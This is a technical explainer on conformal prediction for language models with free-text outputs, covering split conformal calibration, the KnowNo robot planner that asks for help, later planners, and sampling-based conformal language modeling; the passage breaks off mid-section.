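# Conformal prediction when a language model's answer or action is free text

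## Prediction sets, and why free text gives no list of answers to check

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's predictions to build a set of answers, which contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses in advance. It works with any predictive model, however inaccurate, and assumes little about the data. However, it needs a list of possible answers to check. The classes provide that list when a model sorts images into a thousand of them, but a list is hard to supply when a language model replies in sentences.

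In an example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model plans the robot's next step by writing it out in words, and it can write a wrong step with full confidence. If the robot had a short set of actions that reliably included the right one, it could act when the set held one action and ask the user when it held several. Conformal prediction gives "reliably" a definite meaning, which is that over many instructions of the same sort, the set contains the right action at least, say, 90% of the time.

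### Split conformal prediction

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form of the method in 1998. The version in widest use, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 according to the history in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. "Split" refers to the data: one part trains the model, and a separate part sets a threshold. The user first picks a target error rate α (alpha; some papers write ε), the highest acceptable probability that the set misses the correct answer. The procedure then runs as follows, in the form that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, teach it:

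1. Collect a calibration set: n inputs with known correct answers, none of which the model saw in training.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration pair, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
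4. Take as the threshold q the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
5. For a new input x, go through every possible answer y and keep those with s(x, y) ≤ q. The answers kept form the prediction set.

Suppose the robot picks from a fixed menu of ten actions, and its makers have 19 past instructions with the right action marked. With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For the bowl instruction, the model might give 0.55 to heating the plastic bowl and 0.30 to heating the metal one, with the remaining 0.15 spread over the other eight actions. The set then contains both of these actions, so the robot asks which bowl to heat.

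The right action for the new instruction is unknown, but it also has a score, and the set contains that action exactly when its score is at or below q. The 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, and the new score is equally likely to land in any of them. In the first 18 gaps it is below q, the 18th smallest calibration score, so the probability of coverage (the set containing the correct answer) is 18/20, or 90%. For general n, the probability is k/(n + 1). When no two scores tie, this is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only increase coverage.

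The "+1" in step 4 also comes from this count. With ten calibration pairs, the scores make eleven gaps, and the formula picks the tenth smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Picking the ninth because nine is 90% of ten would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

The gaps are equally likely because the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Instructions from one household followed by instructions from another are generally not exchangeable, and neither are the successive steps of a single task, because the robot's first action changes what it sees before the second.

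The score function must also be fixed before calibration. If the makers had tuned the model on the same 19 instructions, it would fit them unusually well and their scores would be too low, so the new score would tend to land in the upper gaps. Full conformal prediction, the older and more general version, avoids splitting the data into training and calibration sets by refitting the model for every possible answer to the new input, so it depends even more on having a list of answers.

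The counting argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target. Such a set is useless even though the guarantee still holds.

### What the 90% averages over

The figure of 18/20 is an average over random draws of both the 19 calibration pairs and the new instruction. In practice the makers calibrate once and then run the robot for months, so the coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets when the data are independent draws and no scores tie. It is a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the worked example this is Beta(18, 2),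 which has a mean of 0.90. About 42% of calibration sets of this size lead to a true coverage below 90%, and about 8% lead to one below 80%. With 1,000 calibration pairs the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

A user who will calibrate only once may therefore want a stronger guarantee, that coverage on all future inputs is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ (delta) over the draw of the calibration set. Here δ is the allowed probability of drawing a calibration set that gives lower coverage. To get this guarantee, the user runs the same procedure at a lower error rate than the one promised, which raises the threshold. Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples and δ = 0.01. With those values, by the Beta formula, a promised error rate of 10% requires calibrating at a rate between 6% and 7%.

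Nineteen examples are too few for such a guarantee. Even with the largest of the 19 scores as the threshold, coverage falls below 90% for 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of calibration sets. Reducing that share to 1% takes at least 44 examples. The stronger guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from a language model in *Conformal Language Modeling* and also state their guarantee in this 1 − δ form.

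Both guarantees apply to a stream of inputs, not to any particular input. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the correct answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. In the kitchen example, a planner could succeed on every clear instruction, fail on every ambiguous one, including the one about the bowl, and still meet its target if ambiguous instructions make up no more than 10% of the total.

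No procedure removes this limit in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for each input under every possible distribution must include every conceivable answer with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, such a method is no better than returning all answers 90% of the time and none otherwise.

Prompts are strings of characters, so they are discrete inputs, and one can compute a separate threshold for each prompt from the calibration pairs that share it. But a prompt that never occurred during calibration has no such pairs, so its threshold is infinite and its prediction set contains every possible answer. The same method is useful for coarse groups of prompts. For example, a robot's makers could calibrate ambiguous instructions separately from clear ones, if they can tell the two apart beforehand and have enough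 examples of each.

### Where free text breaks the recipe

Step 5 goes through every possible answer, which was easy with a menu of ten actions. A planner that writes its next step in words has no such list. Language models compose text from tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, and answers may be of any length.

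A prediction set can contain infinitely many values and still be easy to describe. With temperatures, the values that score under the threshold usually form an interval around the forecast, so two endpoints are enough. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that there is no practical way either to list all texts that score below q or to describe them by some simple structure. A measure of distance between texts does not help, because nobody can write down all the texts within distance q of a given one. Texts a small distance apart can also have very different consequences. Replacing "plastic" with "metal" changes one word of the plan and may start a fire. Many models also give outsiders no probabilities over the space of answers, so a user can only send the prompt and receive one sampled text at a time.

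Free text also distorts the scores, because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same action. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "Heat the food in the plastic bowl", for example, may describe the same action. If the 0.55 that the model gives to this action is spread evenly over fifty wordings, each receives about 0.01. If the calibration set records one of those wordings as the correct answer, its score is about 0.99, which indicates a very poor fit even though the model favours the action. The score should instead use the total probability of all wordings with the right meaning, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a score built on the likelihood of all valid outputs as intractable.

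Different meanings can also be correct together. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, uses the question "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government that the user has in mind. The standard recipe assumes one correct answer Y per input and promises that the set contains it. Quach and colleagues change what the set has to contain. They attach to each input an admission function A, a rule, program or person that decides whether a text is good enough. A text that passes, with A(y) = 1, is admissible. The promise becomes

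P(the set contains some y with A(y) = 1) ≥ 1 − α,

with the 1 − δ qualification around it. Several wordings and several meanings can now count as correct, so this definition deals with both difficulties at once. It also transfers a good deal of trust to the admission function. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* objects that criteria of this kind may let through incomplete or misleading answers, and the conformal guarantee offers no protection against that, since it counts whatever the function accepts.

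Length causes trouble as well. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁).

A text's probability, p(y), is the product of its token probabilities, each at most one, so longer texts tend to be less probable whatever they mean. If each token has probability 0.9, a six-token instruction has probability 0.53 and a sixteen-token instruction 0.19. If the score is one minus p(y), a threshold of 0.80 keeps the short version of an action and drops the long version of the same action. Ren and colleagues call p(y) a rather poor scoring function for this reason, and report that calibrating on it directly performed poorly.

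The coverage theorem holds for any score, so even a score that mostly measures length would give valid sets if someone could list the possible answers. Those sets would be large and would favour short answers over correct ones. But without a list, step 5 is impossible, however good the score is.

### Letting the model write the list

Researchers have two main methods for handling the lack of a list, and in both the model supplies the answers to check. Ren and colleagues' planner, KnowNo, has the model write four candidate next steps, labels them with letters, and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses among the letters. These letters give the standard recipe a finite set of labels, and because each is a single token, the length of the action it represents no longer distorts the score. Quach and colleagues sample candidates from the model one at a time and stop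 once a calibrated rule indicates that the set probably contains an admissible one. Their calibration tunes the sampling procedure, whereas the standard recipe would tune a filter over all possible texts.

Either way, the method can choose only from what the model has generated. The fixed menu of ten actions always included the right one, so the set could miss it only if it scored badly. With free text, the model may never generate the right action. If it writes four ways of heating the metal bowl when the right action is to heat the plastic one, the set cannot contain the right action. Azizi makes the general point that no threshold can bring the correct answer into the set when none of the sampled answers matches it.

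Sampling failure also disturbs calibration. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) notes that the standard nonconformity score is not directly defined for a calibration example whose samples include no admissible answer. Such examples need not be rare. Noorani and colleagues describe users who ask for 90% coverage from models that produce a correct answer within a few attempts only 60% to 70% of the time. For the remaining inputs, the list of sampled answers does not contain the right one, and it is unclear what a 90% guarantee would mean.

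## Turning the next step of a plan into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo, the planner that Ren and colleagues built, makes split conformal prediction usable by turning the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. For a single step, the procedure is:

1. A program assembles a prompt from a list of the objects in view, the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, each with four possible next steps labelled A to D. The model continues the pattern and writes four options for the new scene.
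2. The program adds a catch-all option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
3. A new prompt shows the scene, the instruction and the five options, and asks for the letter of the correct one. The program reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the letters A to E as its next token.
4. The nonconformity score of an option is one minus the probability of its letter. The prediction set consists of the options that score at or below the calibrated threshold q.
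5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot executes it. Otherwise the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or, if it is missing, stops the robot.

One of the paper's prompts describes a counter with a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and gives the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model generates four options: pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. The scene description includes a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the options include a bottom drawer and omit the middle one. After the shuffle, the catch-all option is D, so D is the correct answer for a user who wants the middle drawer.

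Suppose the model gives 0.52 to the top drawer (B), 0.21 to the bottom drawer (C), 0.14 to the catch-all option (D) and the remaining 0.13 to the other two. With q = 0.80, an option needs a probability of at least 0.20, so the set is {B, C} and the robot asks which drawer to use. A user who wants the middle drawer finds neither option right and stops the robot. With q = 0.88, the cutoff falls to 0.12 and D enters the set, so the user can choose D and name the middle drawer. KnowNo's guarantee counts this as a success, although the model never generated the right action.

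The catch-all option also ensures that every calibration example has a correct label with a score, because its letter is the correct one when none of the four written options is right. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the robot fails only when the prediction set leaves out the right letter, so coverage translates directly into completed tasks.

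In most of their single-step experiments, Ren and colleagues set the target error rate α to 0.15. With their 400 calibration scenarios, the basic method would use the 341st smallest score as the threshold. The stronger guarantee, with δ = 0.01, requires calibrating at an error rate of about 11%, which raises the threshold to the 357th smallest score. Average coverage is then about 89%, so the measured success rate should be a little above the guaranteed 85%.

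If the letter probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, no other rule with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average. Real models meet that condition only approximately. A user may also care less about set size than about how often the robot interrupts, and it asks a question whether the set contains two options or four.

### Why the model scores letters and not sentences

Scoring a single letter avoids the length effect that distorts sentence probabilities. To handle paraphrases, Ren and colleagues draw on a method by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, which samples many answers and groups those with the same meaning. KnowNo is meant to get the groups with less computation. Its worked examples show options that differ in meaning, so that each letter can stand for every wording of one action. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" would share a letter with "put the sponge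 in the top drawer by first opening it". But no later step checks that the four options differ in meaning. If the model writes the same action twice, the two letters split its probability, as the two sentences would have.

The paper's appendix tests the choice of score directly. In a tabletop simulation with α = 0.15, the model wrote the options in the usual way, and the researchers then calibrated on three different scores. One was KnowNo's letter probability, another was the raw probability of the option's full sentence, and the last was perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens:

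perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/k) × Σ log p(σᵢ | σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁)).

The three settings differ in what is unclear about the instruction: the name of an object (attribute), a direction (spatial) or a quantity (numeric).

| Setting | Variance of option length | Letters: set size / help rate | Raw probability: set size / help rate | Perplexity: set size / help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 1.18 / 0.18 | 1.33 / 0.32 | 1.35 / 0.36 |
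| Spatial | 2.81 | 2.23 / 0.69 | 2.50 / 0.82 | 2.67 / 0.88 |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 2.17 / 0.79 | 4.06 / 1.00 | 4.06 / 1.00 |

The sentence scores do worst where the options vary most in length. In the numeric setting, they keep about four of the five options on average, and the robot asks for help every time. This fits the length explanation, but perplexity corrects for length and does no better than the raw probability. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format itself makes the model's confidence more accurate. One plausible reason is that the model sees all the options before it answers, whereas a sentence score rates each option alone.

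### When several options are admissible

If the instruction is "Bring me something to drink" and the counter holds a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi, three letters are correct. Calibration needs one score per example. KnowNo uses the admissible option to which the model gives the highest probability,

y* = the option y in Y with the largest f(x, y),

where Y is the set of admissible options and f(x, y) is the probability of y's letter. It then calibrates as if y* were the only correct answer. The proof is short. The same rule picks y* in every scenario, so if the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution, the pairs of scenario and y* are as well. The standard guarantee therefore applies to y*, and a set that contains y* contains at least one admissible option.

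Calibrating on the most probable admissible option keeps the sets small. In the drinks example, KnowNo's set contained only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking a question. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) instead calibrate on the least probable admissible option, which pushes the set to include every admissible option. They do this because they don't want the robot to guess an intention that the user has left unstated.

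Which choice is better depends on why several options look right. A thirsty user may not mind which drink arrives, so a question would be a nuisance, but a user who says "the drawer" may have one drawer in mind. In KnowNo's data, the drawer case has a single correct answer that the instruction does not reveal. In one of the paper's examples, "Put the soda in the drawer" produced a set with just one option, the Coke in the top drawer. The user did mean that, but Ren and colleagues attribute the single-option set to the model's bias towards top drawers. If a user had typed the same words and meant the middle drawer, the robot could have opened the wrong one. The guarantee permits such errors as long as the overall error rate stays within α.

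Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to make the robot reason about the ambiguity itself. Their model scored every subset of the options (already 16 subsets for four options) as a possible complete list of the valid ones, and calibration selected among the subsets. The resulting prediction sets were so conservative that the authors preferred the version that assumes one correct label, even though more than one option can be valid.

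### Experiments on a tabletop and in a kitchen

The tabletop simulation has a robot arm, three blocks and three bowls. The user might call a bowl a "receptacle", ask for "a few blocks", or want one thing "next to" another while privately preferring a particular side. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method in each of the three settings, with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, as the planner. They compared KnowNo at α = 0.15 with four other ways of deciding when to ask:

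- Simple Set ranks the options by letter probability and adds them until the total exceeds 1 − α.
- Ensemble Set does the same with frequencies, by asking the model 20 times with different worked examples and counting its choices.
- Prompt Set asks the model to write out the set of possibly correct letters.
- Binary has the model propose one action and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain".

KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to 85% overall, and the other methods strayed further as the instructions became more ambiguous. Simple Set fails because it assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model is overconfident, the total probability passes 0.85 before the set includes the right option. Ensemble Set did well at moderate success levels but sometimes stopped improving, because in some scenes the model never chose the right letter in 20 attempts. An option with frequency zero cannot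 enter the set until the threshold admits every option. Ensemble Set also needs 20 times the computation. Prompt Set reached only 35% success in the spatial setting, and neither it nor Binary lets the user choose an error rate. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

Another test used a two-armed robot and instructions that were all ambiguous, for example about which side of the table the person was standing on. With α = 0.15, KnowNo reached 84% plan success and asked for help 92% of the time. That much asking is reasonable when every instruction is ambiguous.

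The kitchen experiment was closer to ordinary use. A mobile robot stood at an office counter with drawers and waste bins nearby. The instructions ranged from "Bring me a Coke" to puzzles about pronouns ("There is an apple and bottled water on the counter...it is rotten") and requests that could be read in an unsafe way, such as putting the bowl in the microwave. To compare the methods at equal success, the researchers first used simulation to find the setting at which Simple Set matched KnowNo, an error rate of 0.24. In the table, "plan success" means that the planner arrived at the right action, with help if needed, and "task success" means that the robot also carried it out. The last two rows come from runs without the physical robot.

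| Method and model | Requested success | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Never asks, PaLM-2L | – | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo, instruction-tuned PaLM-2L | 0.85 | 0.86 | – | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – | 2.50 | 0.86 |

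Asking for help raised plan success from 0.62 to 0.87 but required a question on two out of three instructions. KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set. Both methods used the same letter probabilities, and the researchers had tuned Simple Set to the same success rate, so the difference comes from how the methods build their sets. KnowNo compares each option's probability with a fixed cutoff, whereas Simple Set adds options until their combined probability reaches a threshold. The benefit of calibration is that a KnowNo user could request 85% success and get it, while a Simple Set user had to find out by trial that requesting 76% would deliver 87%.

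Task success is lower than plan success because the robot's motor skills worked only about 86% of the time, and the conformal guarantee covers the choice of action but not physical failures such as a dropped bowl. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L shrank the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 0.67 because the reduction came mostly from sets of three and four options.

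### Letter bias

GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. Plan success still stayed at 0.87, because calibration compensated by lowering the cutoff. The program shuffles the options, so the right action is at A or B in about two scenes out of five, and there the model gives it too low a probability. If that probability is often only 0.10, the cutoff has to drop to about 0.10 to reach the required coverage, and wrong options at D and E then easily enter the set. The sets grew to 2.50 options, and the robot asked for help on 86% of instructions.

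These biases differ between models, so no standard correction exists. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method that sends a model many meaningless prompts, records which positions it prefers, and uses the result to place the options. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, whereas earlier work had reported a preference for A. The test could not show whether those models were avoiding the letter itself or the last place in the list.

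Shuffling spreads a model's preference for certain letters evenly over the right and wrong options. It doesn't correct preferences for an option's text, because the text stays the same. *SCOPE* reports that models also tend to choose shorter options, so length can still influence the choice even when the score no longer combines the probabilities of an option's tokens, though probably less than before.

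Models also favor familiar answers, and the preference for the top drawer is a mild example. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the correct one. The models chose a popular wrong option 66% of the time, and their confidence stayed high as accuracy collapsed. The questions were adversarial by design, so the 66% is not an estimate of how often a planner would err in a kitchen. But the same bias matters for a conformal planner because calibration controls only the average error rate. If unusual requests are rare in the calibration set, they will hardly affect the threshold, and the misses will fall mainly on users who want something unusual.

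The KnowNo experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the size of those models' letter biases is a poor guide to current models. Calibration compensates for such biases in the same way for any model, provided it is done on scores from the model in use.

### What the calibration depends on

A calibration example in KnowNo consists of a scene, an instruction and five options, and its label is the letter of the right option. A person can assign the label only after the model has written the options. The guarantee requires that the new example, including its options, come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Changing the prompt that generates the options alters that distribution, even if the scenes and instructions stay the same. For instance, a new prompt might produce more options that paraphrase each other. The right action would then often share its probability with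 a duplicate, so its letter would get a lower probability than it did during calibration, and the old threshold would exclude it too often.

A new model, a new prompt or a different number of options therefore calls for a new calibration. Developers can keep the scenes, the instructions and the users' true goals, but they have to generate the options again, mark the correct letters and recompute the threshold. Ren and colleagues put the labelling of 400 single-step examples at about an hour and a half, which is little work for a research project but more of a burden for a product whose model changes every few months.

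Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) show in *AmbiK* how much the calibrated value can vary with the model. They ran KnowNo on kitchen tasks, with a target of 80% success and 100 calibration examples. The value was 0.17 for Llama-3-8B, 0.26 for Llama-2-7B, and 1.00 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Llama-2-7B still wrote the options but Flan-T5 chose among them, the value more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.57.

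Ivanova and colleagues repeated the original kitchen experiment on its 300 tasks with a newer version of GPT-3.5 and got a success rate of 0.79 and a help rate of 0.85, close to the target and to the original result. On their own benchmark, which has longer plans and about 23 objects per scene, KnowNo did very badly. On unambiguous tasks, its sets contained 28% of the keywords of the intended action with GPT-3.5 and 9% with GPT-4, and the robot never asked for help with either model. They attribute this to overconfidence, since these models put nearly all the probability on one letter.

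Overconfidence alone cannot explain this result. If calibration uses the model's own scores, the cutoff drops until about 80% of the right letters pass, however uneven the probabilities are. Other features of the experiment are more likely causes. The prompt offered four options and no catch-all, so if the model failed to write the right action, no letter stood for it. On ambiguous tasks that depended on the user's preference, any plausible object counted as correct in calibration, but only the one the user meant counted in the test, so calibration and test examples were not exchangeable. Another warning sign is that LAP, a variant of KnowNo that multiplies the letter scores by an estimate of whether each action is feasible, reached a success rate of only 0.17 on the original 300 tasks. Valid calibration would bring any score close to 0.80 if the right option is on the list. The benchmark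 is therefore better evidence of how easily a re-implementation can lose the guarantee than of how good letter scores are.

A change in users' requests also matters. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo with a target of 85% on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. Success was 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. With 100 scenes, GPT-3.5's five-point shortfall is about one and a half standard errors, so the test doesn't settle whether the method fell short of its target. A similar problem arises across successive steps of one plan, where the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls exchangeability less plausible.

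### Later planners

Most successors keep the question format and change what happens before the model picks a letter. In introspective planning, developed by Liang and colleagues, the model first explains, for each of 400 tasks, why the options people marked as valid are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the explanations for the three most similar tasks. The model writes options for the new scene, reasons about them in the same style, and then scores the letters. The test below used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks with additional safety hazards, and both conformal methods had a target of 85%. All figures are percentages.

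| Method | Success | Help rate | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when certain | Set matched the valid options exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

KnowNo met its target, but it asked a needless question on half of the clear tasks. In more than a third of the cases where it acted without asking, it was wrong or overconfident. Both figures are compatible with the guarantee, which holds on average over all tasks. Reasoning before scoring removed most of the needless questions with roughly the same success rate, but it roughly doubled the length of the prompts.

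The last row is awkward for conformal prediction. In the direct version, the model reasons in the same way and then writes down which options are valid, with no threshold. It beats the conformal version on nearly every measure except the help rate, which is slightly higher. Liang and colleagues note that it comes without a guarantee, and nobody can set its error rate in advance. But its 193 successes on 200 independent tasks are also evidence of reliability. If the designers fixed the method before they saw the test tasks, the usual binomial calculation puts the true success rate above 92% with 99% confidence. Conformal calibration has the advantage when the measured success rate is too low for the application, because the user can request a higher rate in exchange for more questions, which the direct method doesn't allow.

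KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the chosen sentence describes, but in the kitchen this assumption failed about one time in seven. Yuan and colleagues instead generate the options from the robot's own control policy, a learned program that turns camera images into movements. They sample several movement sequences from the policy, predict the outcome of each with a learned model of the world, and have a vision-language model describe each outcome in a sentence. Each sentence therefore describes something the robot would probably bring about if it acted. These sentences become the options, followed by "none of the above", and the model again picks by a single token. If the prediction set contains one outcome, the robot goes ahead, and if it contains several, the robot asks the user to clarify. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to demonstrate the skill.

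Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier, uncalibrated steering methods. Their option generator has more parts than KnowNo's, and the threshold depends on the control policy, the world model and the describing model together. The system also retrains its policy on the demonstrations it collects. Retraining changes the options, so by the argument above, the threshold should be recalibrated after each round.

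*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model that chooses among the options for use with conformal prediction, without changing the options themselves. For plans with several steps, it calibrates on the worst-scoring step. Ren and colleagues had already fine-tuned an early GPT-3 model for the simpler task of predicting uncertainty directly, but the model overfitted even with thousands of examples.

When a robot has a fixed list of skills, the standard recipe can use those skills as the options, without a language model to generate them. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot arm that works this way. The system compares a numerical representation of the user's words with one for each skill, and calibrates on the similarity. If the prediction set contains exactly one skill, the system selects it immediately. If the set is empty or contains several skills, the system passes the request to a language model.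 The similarity method handled 230 of 750 test utterances (31%) by itself. A version that used the language model every time needed about four seconds per interaction. The recipe only works without generated candidates for requests that match a skill on the list.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer open questions in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The system translates an instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "visit the kitchen before the office and never enter the lab". It builds the formula piece by piece, with each answer supplying one piece. It uses conformal prediction to check whether each answer is certain enough to use. If an answer is not, the system consults a second language model, and it asks the user for help only if that fails as well.

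## Sampling answers until a calibrated stopping rule is met

In conformal language modeling, which Quach and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, the model keeps writing complete answers until a score for the answers collected so far passes a calibrated threshold. Unlike KnowNo, the method has no catch-all option and no fixed number of candidates.

### If every sample had the same chance of success

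A toy case in the paper shows the idea without any calibration. Suppose each answer has the same probability p of being admissible, independently of the others, and the user knows p. The probability that k answers are all inadmissible is (1 − p)ᵏ. To bring this down to the target error rate α, the user needs

k = ⌈log α / log(1 − p)⌉

samples. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the fraction is 6.46, so seven samples suffice. All seven fail with probability 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, whereas six would all fail with probability 0.12.

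In practice, nobody knows p for a new prompt, and it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose p is 0.55 for half of the prompts and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven samples miss on 35% of prompts, nearly all of them hard ones. With a fixed number of samples, getting the miss rate down to 10% takes 32 samples on every prompt, although three would be enough for an easy one.

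Fixing the number of samples in advance also makes no use of what they contain. The program has the text of each answer, and often the probability the model gave it, before it draws another. Quach and colleagues therefore stop sampling when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, which can take one sample on an easy prompt and many on a hard one.

### The sampling loop

The algorithm uses three functions. Q rates the quality of a single answer, S measures the similarity of two answers, and F scores the whole set. Each has a threshold: λ₂ for quality, λ₁ for similarity and λ₃ for the set score. The user also fixes a sampling budget K, the largest number of samples allowed for one input. For a new prompt x, the program starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

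1. Draw an answer y from the model.
2. If Q(x, y) is below λ₂, discard y and return to step 1.
3. If the similarity of y to any answer already in the set is above λ₁, discard y and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, add y to the set.
5. Compute F for the set. If it is at least λ₃, stop and return the set. If not, return to step 1.

Discarded answers count towards the budget. After K draws the program returns whatever it has collected, even if the score never reached λ₃.

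In the experiments, Q is the model's probability for the answer with a correction for length:

Q(x, y) = exp(log p(y | x) / L), where L = ((5 + number of tokens) / 6)^0.6.

The correction is only partial. The six-token and sixteen-token instructions from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.19, get quality scores of 0.64 and 0.45. For a full X-ray report, Q can still be below 0.0001.

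Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and compares it with their lengths. This works for spotting a summary that repeats an earlier one with a few words changed, but it would be risky for a robot's instructions. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" share six of their seven words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.86. In one of the paper's examples the calibrated λ₁ is 0.74, a setting that would reject the plastic-bowl instruction as a duplicate of the metal-bowl one. Calibration would count such errors as misses, so the guarantee would still hold, but fewer settings would qualify.

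The paper compares four versions of the set score F:

- FIRST-K counts the samples drawn and discards nothing, as in the toy case.
- FIRST-K+REJECT also counts the samples drawn, but it discards duplicates.
- MAX takes the quality of the best answer in the set, on the reasoning that a set is only as good as its best member.
- SUM adds up the quality of all the answers in the set.

One of the paper's chest X-rays shows an enlarged heart and signs of fluid in the lungs. The program used the SUM score with λ₃ = 0.000282, and the quality threshold was so low that all five reports the model wrote passed it. After four reports the sum was 0.000255, just below λ₃. The fifth report scored 0.000469 and brought the sum to 0.000724, so the program stopped. None of the five reports in the set was admissible.

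### Testing thresholds as hypotheses

Split conformal prediction has one threshold q, and raising it can only add answers to the set, so sorting the calibration scores is enough to find the right value. The three thresholds here don't have such a consistent effect. Raising the quality threshold can increase the miss rate by discarding admissible answers, or reduce it by slowing the growth of the SUM score, so that the model draws more samples and may find an admissible one.

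Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, point out that conformal prediction cannot calibrate several parameters at once, and that conformal language modeling is, despite its name, not conformal prediction in the strict sense. It relies on a more general framework from *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats the choice of thresholds as a series of hypothesis tests:

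1. Make a finite list of triples (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃). Ten values for each threshold give 1,000 triples.
2. For each triple, run the sampling loop on n calibration prompts and count the misses, meaning the prompts whose set contains no admissible answer.
3. Associate with each triple the hypothesis that it misses too often, with a true miss rate above α. Compute a p-value for that hypothesis from the number of misses.
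4. Keep the triples whose hypotheses the tests reject, using a procedure that limits the probability of even one wrong rejection to δ.

The program can draw K answers for each calibration prompt once, judge them with the admission function, and replay the loop on the stored answers for each triple of thresholds. With 200 prompts and K = 20, this still requires up to 4,000 judgements.

The p-value in step 3 is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly α:

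p-value = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed misses).

With n = 200 and α = 0.1, a triple that only just misses its target would produce 20 misses on average. The p-values for smaller numbers are:

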